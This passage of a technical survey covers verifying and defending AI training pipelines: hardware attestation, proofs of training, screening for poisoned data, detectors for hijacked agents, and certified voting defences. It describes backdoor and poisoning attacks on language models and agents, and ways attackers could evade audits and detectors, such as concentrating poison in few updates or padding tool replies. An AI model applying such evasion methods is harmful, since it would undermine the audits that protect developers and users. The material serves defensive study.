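The signatures on a pipeline are only as reliable as the machines that produce them. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they expected, a process called attestation. NVIDIA has extended this protection to graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the links between chips and that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

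A signed record of the initial software shows which program started, but not which data it used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a method, developed by the company EQTY, that also records the data. The hardware keys sign a record of the initial software and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs any data or code that the program loads for training. An auditor can compare these signed records with the declared dataset. Undeclared data would appear as an extra entry, provided the program cannot load files without recording them.

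The measured overhead is low, but the measurements cover only part of the problem. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a full attestation of a system with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H200 GPU took about 1.18 seconds, 1.27% longer than the attestation built into the hardware. This delay occurs when a developer checks a machine, not at every training step. For computation inside the protected area, *Atlas* (2025) cites a system by Chrapek and colleagues that fine-tunes language models on Intel processors with less than 10% overhead for models like Llama 2.

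Neither figure measures the overhead of protected training across many GPUs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full training inside a protected processor as often impractical. Its design keeps the model and the checking software inside the protected processor, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, and recomputes a random sample of the results. A developer with older GPUs could use this approach, but it offers only a probability of catching errors instead of certainty about each calculation.

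With any of these designs, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program the chip attests. The developer under audit may also have physical possession of the machine. A developer who extracted a signing key from a chip could produce attestations for training that never happened.

### Checking a claim after training

Auditors can also check a developer's claims without special hardware by repeating some of the work. In an early method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. The auditor repeats part of the training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers showed that a dishonest developer could construct records that pass this check with less work than honest training takes.

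Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed stronger checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, using a four-step protocol called proof-of-training-data.

1. The developer hashes every record and combines the hashes with a random number *r* to produce a seed: *s* = H(H(*d*<sub>1</sub>), H(*d*<sub>2</sub>), …, H(*d*<sub>*n*</sub>), *r*). The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data.
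2. The developer trains the model and gives the auditor the data, code and checkpoints.
3. The auditor recomputes the seed and tests a sample of records against the checkpoints. A model temporarily fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so each record should show this effect at the right time.
4. The auditor repeats the training between some checkpoints, especially where the weights changed by a suspicious amount.

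Changing a single bit of one record would produce an unrelated data order. This makes it very hard for a developer to later invent a false dataset that fits the checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on published Pythia models with up to a billion. With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks used 1.3% as much computing power as the original training, not counting the computing power needed to repeat segments. The checks detected when developers had joined two training runs or left out data they claimed to have used.

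Undeclared additions are harder to catch, because the auditor can't test for records it has never seen. Repeating a segment revealed additions as small as 5% extra data from a different source. But the 250 documents that planted Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor contained 420,000 tokens, which would be less than 0.1% of the roughly 490 million tokens in each segment of the GPT-2 run. Hardware noise makes even honest runs differ slightly, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences. An auditor who repeated three of the 18 segments at random would have only a 17% chance of including the one with the added data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

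The auditor has to see confidential data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The auditor would hold only hashes of the confidential files.

### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every training update instead of occasional checkpoints. Before each update, the software records fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data and the optimizer, which calculates how to adjust the weights. After the update, it records the new weights and optimizer. It then uses these entries to select at random whether to repeat the update. The developer has to commit to the result of an update before learning whether the software will repeat it. Each entry is signed and contains the hash of the previous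 one.

If the software checks a fraction *p* of updates and always detects a bad update that it repeats, the chance of catching *k* bad updates is roughly

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Liu and Sharma checked 1% of updates. If a developer secretly adds 250 documents, one in each of 250 updates, the chance of detection is about 92%. It falls to 22% with ten documents in each of 25 updates, and to 1% with all of them in a single update. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection, but they spread their test attacks evenly, so that result doesn't apply to concentrated additions. Concentrating the documents could weaken the attack, however, since Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when many fell in the same batch.

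A developer might also restart training until the random checks miss the bad updates. The paper's rules prevent this because each attempt is registered and an abandoned run counts as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that a developer would need about 100 full training runs on average to cheat successfully, but this is true only for an attack with about 460 bad updates. An attack with one bad update would succeed on the first attempt 99% of the time, so the registration rule matters more than they suggest.

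The system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use in tests of models with up to 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs. Its practical version relies on obfuscated signing software on the developer's own machine, and assumes that the developer can't copy or alter it, despite having a strong incentive to try. Liu and Sharma describe a safer version that proves the software's work cryptographically, but their speed measurements come from the practical one.

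An auditor can also use the log to check whether a passage is in the training data. The search compares fingerprints of fixed-length token sequences, so it would miss a paraphrase.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights. A commitment hides the contents but prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer then proves that a stated training procedure, run on the committed data, produced the committed weights. The data can stay private, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure does not, because it is part of the public check.

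These proofs cover every calculation, so they don't have the sampling problem, but they are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares published systems and reports that Kaizen took 882 seconds per update to prove the training of an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that speed, 18,000 updates, the number in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take about six months to prove, even for this much smaller model. Liu and Sharma cite another system that needs less than a second per update at 10 million parameters, which would reduce the time to under five hours. But 10 million parameters is a tenth of the size of the smallest model Liu and Sharma tested, and about 0.5% of the size of the largest.

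Fine-tuning may be more manageable, because low-rank adaptation trains only a small addition to the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for proofs that link such fine-tuning to a committed dataset. If each of the manufacturer's 4,000 recordings took one step and fitted within the 2,048 tokens tested, the proof would take between 19 and 35 hours. That would be practical for many companies, but the figures need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

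A developer can also prove a property of the finished model instead of its training. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, the estimated proving time is 131 seconds, which is the sum of separate benchmarks of the main operations and not the measured time of a complete proof. The proof does not show which data trained the model, and a backdoored model can pass if the auditor's text doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger.

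*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who knows the audit data beforehand can cheat in such audits without breaking any cryptography. The developer writes training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on the audit and badly elsewhere. One such model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because they appeared to rely on public test data. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by making the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the text.

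*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and model weights, then proves that the weights were produced by training on that dataset. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the committed data or model. For example, they might ask how many records came from a particular supplier's website and receive an answer with proof that it was calculated correctly, without seeing the records. The answer would still depend on the developer labelling the sources honestly.

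| Scheme | Largest model tested | Cost | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded data order, memorisation tests and repeated segments (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus repeated segments | Small additions |
| Signed record of every update, with 1% repeated (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Additions in few updates; tampering with the signing software |
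| Proof of every update (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per update | Too slow for large models |
| Proof of training, then audit questions (ZKAudit) | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per update | Too slow for large models; false source labels |
| Proof of low-rank fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Additions of rank 8 and 16 | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Doesn't cover the base model's earlier training |
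| Proof of performance on chosen text (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds, estimated from parts | Doesn't identify the training data |

### Data that keeps changing

In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions affect what it sees next, so there is no complete dataset to hash before training starts. Choi and colleagues say this is why their protocol doesn't apply to it, but they offer a version for data that arrives in batches. The developer closes each batch, derives a new seed from it and trains on it before receiving the next. Each batch has to be large enough that the developer can't try every order to find a convenient one. The manufacturer could handle its buyers' feedback this way, closing the file every Friday and publishing its root before training.

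For a practice environment, the manufacturer can take a snapshot of the test ordering system, its database and the grader, hash the snapshot, and restore it before each attempt. It can't restore a supplier's live website, but its software can save every response from the site, with the time and a hash, in an append-only log. In a replay, the agent receives the saved responses instead of contacting the site. An auditor can use the replay to check that the approved grader gives the rewards recorded in the log.

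Replay is difficult if the agent acts differently the second time, perhaps because of small numerical differences between processors. The log then contains no response to the new action. The auditor could instead feed in the recorded actions and check that the saved model was reasonably likely to choose them, though this leaves some room for cheating. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* also identifies reinforcement learning with a learned reward model as especially hard to replicate.

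A dishonest vendor could also write invented pages into a log of web pages from the start. An ordinary encrypted connection protects a page in transit but doesn't leave a signature that an outsider can check later. Publishing the log's root each day limits how long the vendor has to insert false pages. For example, if the vendor published a root in March, it could not add a page to the March log in June without someone noticing.

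### What each check can detect

| Problem | What can detect it | When detection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data altered in storage | A signature, or a hash made earlier and stored elsewhere | The intruder has the signing key or can also replace the hash |
| Data altered in transit | The sender's signature, or a hash obtained by another route | The recipient has the wrong public key, or the same intruder controls both routes |
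| Data substituted at source | A hash published when someone listed the item | The substitution came before the hash, or nobody made one |
| Data malicious when created | None of these methods | Hashes, signatures, attestations and training proofs can all be valid |
| Undeclared data added to training | Attested software that records everything it loads, repeated updates, or a proof of the whole training run | The software has an unrecorded input, the additions fall outside the repeated updates, or the model is too large for a full proof |

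## Screening data before training

If a supplier publishes a malicious page and signs it with its own key, the page passes every integrity check. Screening means examining each record's source, content or effects before training and discarding any that look suspicious. Two rates describe how well a screen works. The true positive rate is the share of bad records it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good records it flags.

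### What each kind of screen looks for

The simplest screens use only a record's source. Developers block some sites and give more weight to publishers they trust. A blocklist misses sites that nobody has identified as malicious yet, and trusting a publisher doesn't help when an attacker breaks into its site or posts in its comment section.

Simple rules discard text that is too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and deduplication removes copies. But deduplication can miss a comment that a spammer posts on thousands of pages. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication step to their filters, just as much planted text survived, because the step compared whole documents and the same comment on two different pages produces two different documents. Comparing passages would catch exact copies, but an attacker can easily vary the wording. Hu and colleagues combined 20 technical fields,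 500 topics in each and 50 writing styles, which is enough for half a million distinct documents.

Statistical screens flag records that differ from the rest. They work well on gibberish and odd trigger strings but poorly on poison that resembles ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on instructions, responses and the two together, and most configurations found no poisoned examples. Another method drops the records that a model predicts least accurately during training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), dropping the least accurately predicted half of 10,000 records removed 48% of the poisoned ones, about the same as dropping half at random. The poison taught the model to refuse certain requests, and models learn refusals easily, so the poisoned records were not especially hard to predict.

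A classifier or language-model judge evaluates what the text means. The poisoned text it has the most trouble detecting is ordinary prose that states a false rule, such as Hu and colleagues' declarations, because it would have to identify the rule as false.

Comparing independent sources can help detect a false price, but no other source will contradict a rule about a system that the attacker made up. Rejecting every uncorroborated statement would also remove a lot of specialist knowledge.

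When the training data consists of recordings of a teacher agent, the developer can also repeat the task in a clean copy of the website. If the teacher sent account details to a stranger only in the original run, something on the page probably caused it. This check misses bad habits the teacher already had, because they will appear in both runs. It also roughly doubles the cost of recording, and it gives false alarms when the teacher takes a different route the second time.

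The most expensive screen is to train a trial model on each source separately and test how it behaves. This could reveal a preference hidden in text where no single record has a fault. It will miss a backdoor unless the tests contain the trigger, and it can miss poison spread across several vendors. In the tool-use experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 40 bad recordings had no effect and 100 gave the attacker near-complete control. If the effect depends on the number of bad recordings, three vendors with 40 each would all pass their trials, but the combined dataset would contain 120, enough for the attack to work.

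### How much poison gets through

The amount of poison that survives a screen is

poison left = number planted × (1 − true positive rate)

Suppose a developer has one million trajectories, 250 of which are bad, and a detector that flags 90% of the bad trajectories and 1% of the good ones.

- Bad trajectories left: 250 × 0.1 = 25
- Good trajectories flagged: 999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 225 ÷ (225 + 9,998) ≈ 2.2%

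A developer loses little by discarding 10,000 false alarms, which make up only 1% of the data. Having a person review every flagged trajectory for ten minutes, however, would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

The 25 poisoned examples that remain are fewer than any published fine-tuning experiment described here needed for a working backdoor. But the minimum varies a lot. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent run a malicious tool call without telling the user. In 161 runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, compared with about 100 in Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use experiment. A developer can't know in advance which minimum applies to its own model and the attacker's chosen behaviour.

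An attacker can also make up for screening by planting more bad recordings. If 100 are enough for the attack to work and the screen catches 90%, the attacker needs to plant 1,000. That is a serious obstacle for someone bribing annotators, but not for someone who owns a website that the teacher visits all day. This calculation also gives only an average. When all the bad recordings come from one template, the screen may well catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

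Hu and colleagues argue that filters for pretraining data need near-perfect recall (a true positive rate close to 100%), because so little poison is enough for an attack. Their own results suggest that an imperfect filter can still make a large difference when the planted behaviour is hard to learn. A filter that caught 90% of their poison would reduce it from 0.1% of the corpus to 0.01%. In their largest model, with the rare-string trigger, that reduction lowered the attack success rate over 32 attempts from 20.0% to 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the team did not test the lower amount with the more dangerous file-path trigger.

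### Four safety filters on poisoned recordings

Boisvert and colleagues ran four publicly available safety filters, known as guardrail models, on their poisoned training data. Each cell below gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Guardrail model | Web, direct poisoning | Web, poisoned environment | Customer service, direct poisoning | Customer service, poisoned environment |
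|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

Most caught almost nothing. The exception was AprielGuard on web pages with planted instructions, where it caught 69.3% of the bad samples without a false alarm. There were 1,242 bad samples, so about 381 would remain:

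1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381

(Boisvert and colleagues give 372.) In their direct-poisoning experiment, 225 samples were the fewest that had any effect. To leave fewer than 225, a filter would need a true positive rate above

1 − 225 ÷ 1,242 ≈ 82%

The comparison with 225 bad recordings is only approximate. That figure comes from a different trigger, and the attack barely worked at 225 but succeeded 99.1% of the time at 454. A model trained on the remaining 381 could fall anywhere between those results. For customer service, the best filter would leave 158 of 200 bad recordings, and 100 were more than enough for the direct attack to work.

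GPT-OSS-Safeguard raised false alarms on about half of the good customer-service data because it flagged any personal information, and addresses and card numbers appear nearly everywhere in this benchmark. It often flagged the customer's message instead of the tool reply that contained the planted instruction, which the researchers counted as a miss. A developer who discarded every recording that contained a flag would therefore catch more poisoned data than the table shows, but would also lose about half of the good recordings.

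The filters are also language models, so instructions in the data can affect them. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that this is why Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard did even worse on the poisoned-environment web data than on the directly poisoned data. The evidence for this is thin, since neither filter caught even 1% of the directly poisoned data.

These results are a good reason not to rely on a general safety filter, but they are weak evidence of what a purpose-built detector could do. A general filter checks whether a piece of text is harmful. Sending an address to a web service is an ordinary action, malicious here only because the customer never asked for it. A detector needs the customer's request and the steps that led to the action to recognise this, but the guardrails analysed inputs and outputs in isolation.

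### Detectors built for agent recordings

Several research groups have built detectors that examine a whole recording. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of such detectors and reports new tests. The paper covers deployed agents that obey injected instructions, but a poisoned teacher's recording contains much the same evidence.

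The most promising detector tested was AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta that asks a language model whether each action pursues a goal the user didn't set. The model sees the user's request and the agent's actions but not the text that tools returned, so an injected instruction can't influence the model directly. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck caught 88.3% of hijacked runs on the AgentDojo benchmark and flagged 3.8% of good ones. On AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark that includes harmless runs made to resemble attacks, it caught 87.4% of hijacked runs and flagged 31.3% of good ones.

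If those rates held for Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned web data, about 150 of the 1,242 bad samples would remain, below 225. The developer would lose between 2,000 and 16,500 of roughly 53,000 good samples. This estimate is optimistic, because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, and many of the web samples show only one step of a longer run.

Detectors trained on examples performed well on the dataset they were trained on, but not on a different one. Abbasi and colleagues measured the chance that a detector gives a random bad recording a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, where it was trained, but 0.520 on AgentDojo, because it had learned to recognise the templates that generated AgentDrift's text. AgentDojo has a similar weakness, since five fixed attack phrases appear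 in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in none of its clean ones.

This makes other published scores hard to interpret. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) summarises several. TraceAegis reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.94, but needs labelled templates for each scenario. MindGuard reports an average precision of 94% to 99% on poisoned tools, but needs access to the model's internal attention weights, which someone who buys recordings of a commercial model won't have.

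There is better evidence that specialised training helps with unintentional mistakes. *TrajAD* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to find errors in recordings, and it beat general-purpose models. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model identified faulty recordings better than GPT-5.4, which had no task-specific training, regardless of which agent had produced them. Neither test involved an attacker trying to avoid detection.

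*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run-time defence that looks for backdoors by checking whether an agent's actions match its stated reasoning, and whether the task implied by that reasoning matches the user's request. A developer could run the same check on recordings that include the teacher's reasoning. It would be less useful for NNetNav data, because another model writes the goal afterwards to fit the steps.

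A screen should also distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones. *AgentDrift* (2026) includes runs in which the agent reads a malicious instruction, explains why it won't comply and finishes the original task. Recordings of these runs are good training data because they show the student how to resist, but a filter that removes every recording containing attack text would discard them.

### When the attacker knows the filter

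Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Their own experiment suggests this gap matters, because their trained detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, which the attacker partly controls. Adding 1,200 characters to each malicious reply reduced one detector's true positive rate from 77.1% to 3.3% and another's from 68.2% to zero. Such padding is easy to add, but they didn't check whether the longer instructions would still fool an agent.

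In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, filters failed even though the defender had detailed knowledge of the attack. The researchers used a teacher model that favoured a target, such as the United Kingdom, to write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns or that a judge model considered favourable to the target. A second judge, given a description of the target, the method and the teacher, with examples, flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the remaining answers. With similar information about two cruder attacks, the judge had caught all of the poisoned data.

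Removing the flagged answers achieved little. When the target was Catholicism, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers after training on the filtered data, compared with 64% after the researchers removed a tenth of the data at random. Having another model paraphrase every answer worked better, but GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism in 44% of answers.

The setting was unusually hard for four statistical defences that look for a minority of unusual answers, because every answer in these datasets came from the biased teacher and there was no clean majority for comparison. The effect depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Mixing a suspect source with plenty of clean data should therefore weaken a hidden preference, but may do little against a triggered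 backdoor.

*TraceGuard* (2026) tries to detect poisoned examples by comparing data across a whole corpus of images and captions. The premise is that poisoned examples have to influence training collectively, so they should share patterns that a filter can find. The method ranks examples in several ways, checks where the rankings agree, and sets how much to remove without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations, but the paper lists adaptive attacks and false alarms on clean data as unsolved problems. Web prose may be harder to screen because it has no match between image and caption to check.

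Knowing how a filter works doesn't always help an attacker. Graf and colleagues' planted comments were no more likely to survive filtering after repeated revision, because the published filters' decisions depended mostly on the surrounding page. A developer can also keep its filter thresholds private and add a screen that uses a different signal. Two screens that each miss 30% of the poison would together miss 9% if their errors were independent, but if both rely on odd wording, fluently written poison will pass both.

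### Setting thresholds for different sources

A detector with an acceptable overall false positive rate can still wrongly flag a large share of one part of the data. If 20,000 of the million trajectories in the earlier example involve Lithuanian suppliers, a detector could wrongly flag half of them and nothing else, and its overall false positive rate would still be 1%. Rare languages and specialist fields are especially at risk, because a screen trained mostly on other text treats them as unusual.

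Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect with agent recordings. They trained detectors on four domains, such as email and coding, and tested them on a fifth. One detector's false positive rate was 12% to 32% in familiar domains, but 50% to 72% in new ones. Adjusting the threshold with 200 unlabelled recordings from the new domain lowered the average to between 22% and 31%. The same adjustment made another detector miss most attacks, so a developer probably needs some labelled examples from each source.

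Those examples shouldn't all come from the source under test. If most of a vendor's recordings contain the same leak, a threshold that flags the most unusual 1% won't catch it. The pump manufacturer could instead set the threshold with a few dozen of its own recordings, made with the same suppliers and in the same languages.

The evidence from pretraining is about text quality, not poisoning, but it supports setting separate thresholds for each language. *FineWeb2* (2025) set each language's limits from reference text such as Wikipedia, and this improved models in all nine test languages. The researchers excluded filter settings that removed more than 75% of a language's text, so a careless threshold can discard most of the data. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) found that separate limits still gave uneven results. The documents these filters kept in Lithuanian had much higher educational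 scores than those kept in other languages. The scores of kept and discarded documents also overlapped considerably, which suggests that the filters removed useful text.

Many languages don't have enough good text to train their own quality classifier. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers trained on many languages together. For languages with little text, these did at least as well as single-language classifiers. For French, which has more text, getting the full benefit still required adjusting how strict the filter was.

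Strict filtering can improve a model even though it discards data. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models trained several times over a small, strictly filtered set did better than models trained once on a larger, less filtered one. This may not hold for most other languages, which have far less text than German. Higher-quality data also isn't necessarily less poisoned. Graf and colleagues' filters removed most of the text but reduced the share of poison only slightly, because they passed pages with planted comments and pages with original comments at similar rates.

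### Tracing bad behaviour back to records

If poison gets through and the agent later misbehaves, data attribution can help to find the records responsible. The direct method is to remove a record, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes, but nobody can afford to do this for every record. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training record *z* and an example *q* of the bad behaviour,

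change in loss on *q* after removing *z* ≈ (1/*n*) *g*<sub>*q*</sub><sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>*z*</sub>

Here *n* is the number of training records, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. The gradient *g* is the change in the weights that would increase that loss fastest. The Hessian *H* describes how the loss on the whole dataset curves around the current weights, and therefore how strongly the other records constrain them. A large positive result means the model would be less likely to produce *q* if *z* had been left out of training.

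*H* has an entry for every pair of weights. A model with 8 billion parameters would need 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, which no computer can store. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) credits approximations of *H* with making influence functions usable on language models. The software still has to compare *q* with every candidate record, which is slow for a pretraining corpus. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also cites several studies that found the estimates unstable and inaccurate in large networks.

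Checking the estimates also takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how models learn grammar, checked its attributions by retraining. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or a month on eight GPUs.

Even a good estimate may not identify the poisoned data. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that records with high scores were on average relevant to the behaviour, but didn't always have the property the investigator was looking for. In a search for the source of a leak, the top of the list might therefore include harmless recordings that involve the same tool or the same kind of order.

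*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested attribution on a backdoor in Qwen3-8B. The trigger also appeared in harmless training examples, so searching for the trigger alone would flag those too. The best way to specify the bad behaviour depended on both the kind of corruption and the attribution method. An investigator who doesn't know what the attacker did would have to try several specifications, and each may flag different records.

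The choice of attribution method could also affect a dispute between a developer and a vendor. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever supports their claim. If the manufacturer accused its vendor of supplying poisoned demonstrations, the two should agree on the methods before seeing the results.

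Backdoors pose another difficulty because the formula estimates the effect of removing one record. If the data contains 200 bad recordings and 100 are enough to create the backdoor, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The bad recordings may still rank highest, but their individual scores could greatly understate their combined effect. Attribution also requires an example of the bad behaviour, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

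The manufacturer could feasibly rank its own 4,000 recordings, though it has no access to its base model's pretraining corpus. It could then check the provenance records for a website, vendor or date that the highest-ranked recordings share, and retrain without the whole group that shares it. If the leak disappears, the group probably contained the cause, even if the ranking was wrong about some individual recordings.

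## Limiting, detecting and removing planted behaviour in a trained model

Some poisoned records will get through any screen. To prepare for them, a developer can train the model in a way that limits how much a few records can change it. After training, the developer or a buyer can search the model for planted behaviour and try to remove any they find. Only the limits imposed during training come with proofs, and those proofs cover less than a buyer might assume.

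### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certified defence is a training or inference method with a proof that up to a stated number of bad records cannot change a given output. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes one that splits the training data into *k* parts and trains a separate model on each. It runs every new input through all *k* models and returns the most common answer.

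The proof is short. Each record belongs to one part, so inserting or deleting a record can corrupt at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the winner's lead by two. Rounding down, the vote therefore withstands

bad records withstood = ⌊(votes for winner − votes for runner-up) / 2⌋

Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16. If ties go to the original winner, the answer stays the same after up to nine insertions or deletions, because nine could at most produce a tie at 25 votes each. If ties go to the runner-up, the limit is eight. Editing a record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the edited version may land in a different part of the training data, so the limit is four edits under either rule.

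The rule that assigns records to parts has to depend only on each record's content. If the developer dealt the records out in order, inserting one near the start would shift all the later ones into different parts and could affect every model. Levine and Feizi assign records with a hash function. They also sort the records within each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.

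How much poison the vote withstands depends heavily on the task. In Levine and Feizi's tests, the classifications of at least half of the images of handwritten digits withstood more than 500 insertions or deletions of training examples. The figure was 20 for traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Using more parts raises the largest possible lead in the vote, but each model then learns from fewer examples, makes more mistakes and agrees less with the others. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition-and-vote is close to the best possible defence if each model uses the most data-efficient learner available, though this depends on an unproven conjecture.

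This is why the method suits small classifiers better than large pretrained models. To withstand 250 bad records, the number that planted Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, it needs a lead of 500 votes and so at least 500 models. Five hundred digit classifiers take little compute. Five hundred language models pretrained from scratch would each see only 0.2% of the corpus, and the developer would have to run all of them to produce each token. Language models can also express the same answer in many ways, so two models that agree may still vote differently.

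### Certificates for a fine-tuned agent

Fine-tuning is a better fit, because a pretrained model can learn a new task from relatively few examples. Ghitu and Wicker applied the method to an agent's choice of tool in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. In the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 bad examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The highest possible number with 500 models is 250, so nearly all the models must have agreed in at least half of the test cases.

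The combined system chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A comparison with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples would be more useful to a developer deciding whether to use the method. A certificate doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a wrong choice gets the highest possible certificate if all 500 models make it.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. With enough processors to run them all at once, the delay would fall to 0.3 seconds, but the system would still need 500 times as much computation as one model. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy. This made the system up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

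The pump manufacturer has 4,000 recordings. For voting to withstand 100 bad recordings, which were enough to plant behaviour in Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use experiment, the manufacturer would need at least 200 models with 20 recordings each. That might be too few for an agent to learn the ordering system. Voting would be most practical if the manufacturer used it only for actions such as approving a payment, where a delay of a minute or two does little harm.

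Certifying a whole reply is harder than certifying one choice, because a change to one token affects every token after it. The models have to vote on each token before producing the next, and the passage is only as secure as its least secure token. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three models on separate parts of a set of human preferences. With the basic vote, they could certify about the first six tokens of a reply against any change when there was one bad record, but less than one token on average when there were nine.

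A developer may not need to rule out every change, since many changes of wording are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore calculate how many bad records an attacker would need to produce one particular harmful output. In the 34-to-16 vote, corrupting ten models is enough to make the runner-up win. An attacker who wants an answer that no model voted for has to corrupt 18, because that answer must overtake both of the others.

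The vote can also help when no certificate applies. Ghitu and Wicker tested a published attack that manipulates 10% of the preference data. In the most affected case, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. With that much poison, every model's share of the data almost certainly contained bad records, so no certificate applied. One possible explanation is that each model learned the planted behaviour less reliably from a twentieth of the data, and the vote then suppressed whatever only a minority had learned.

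The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same base model, so if that model has a backdoor, they may all vote for the attacker's action.

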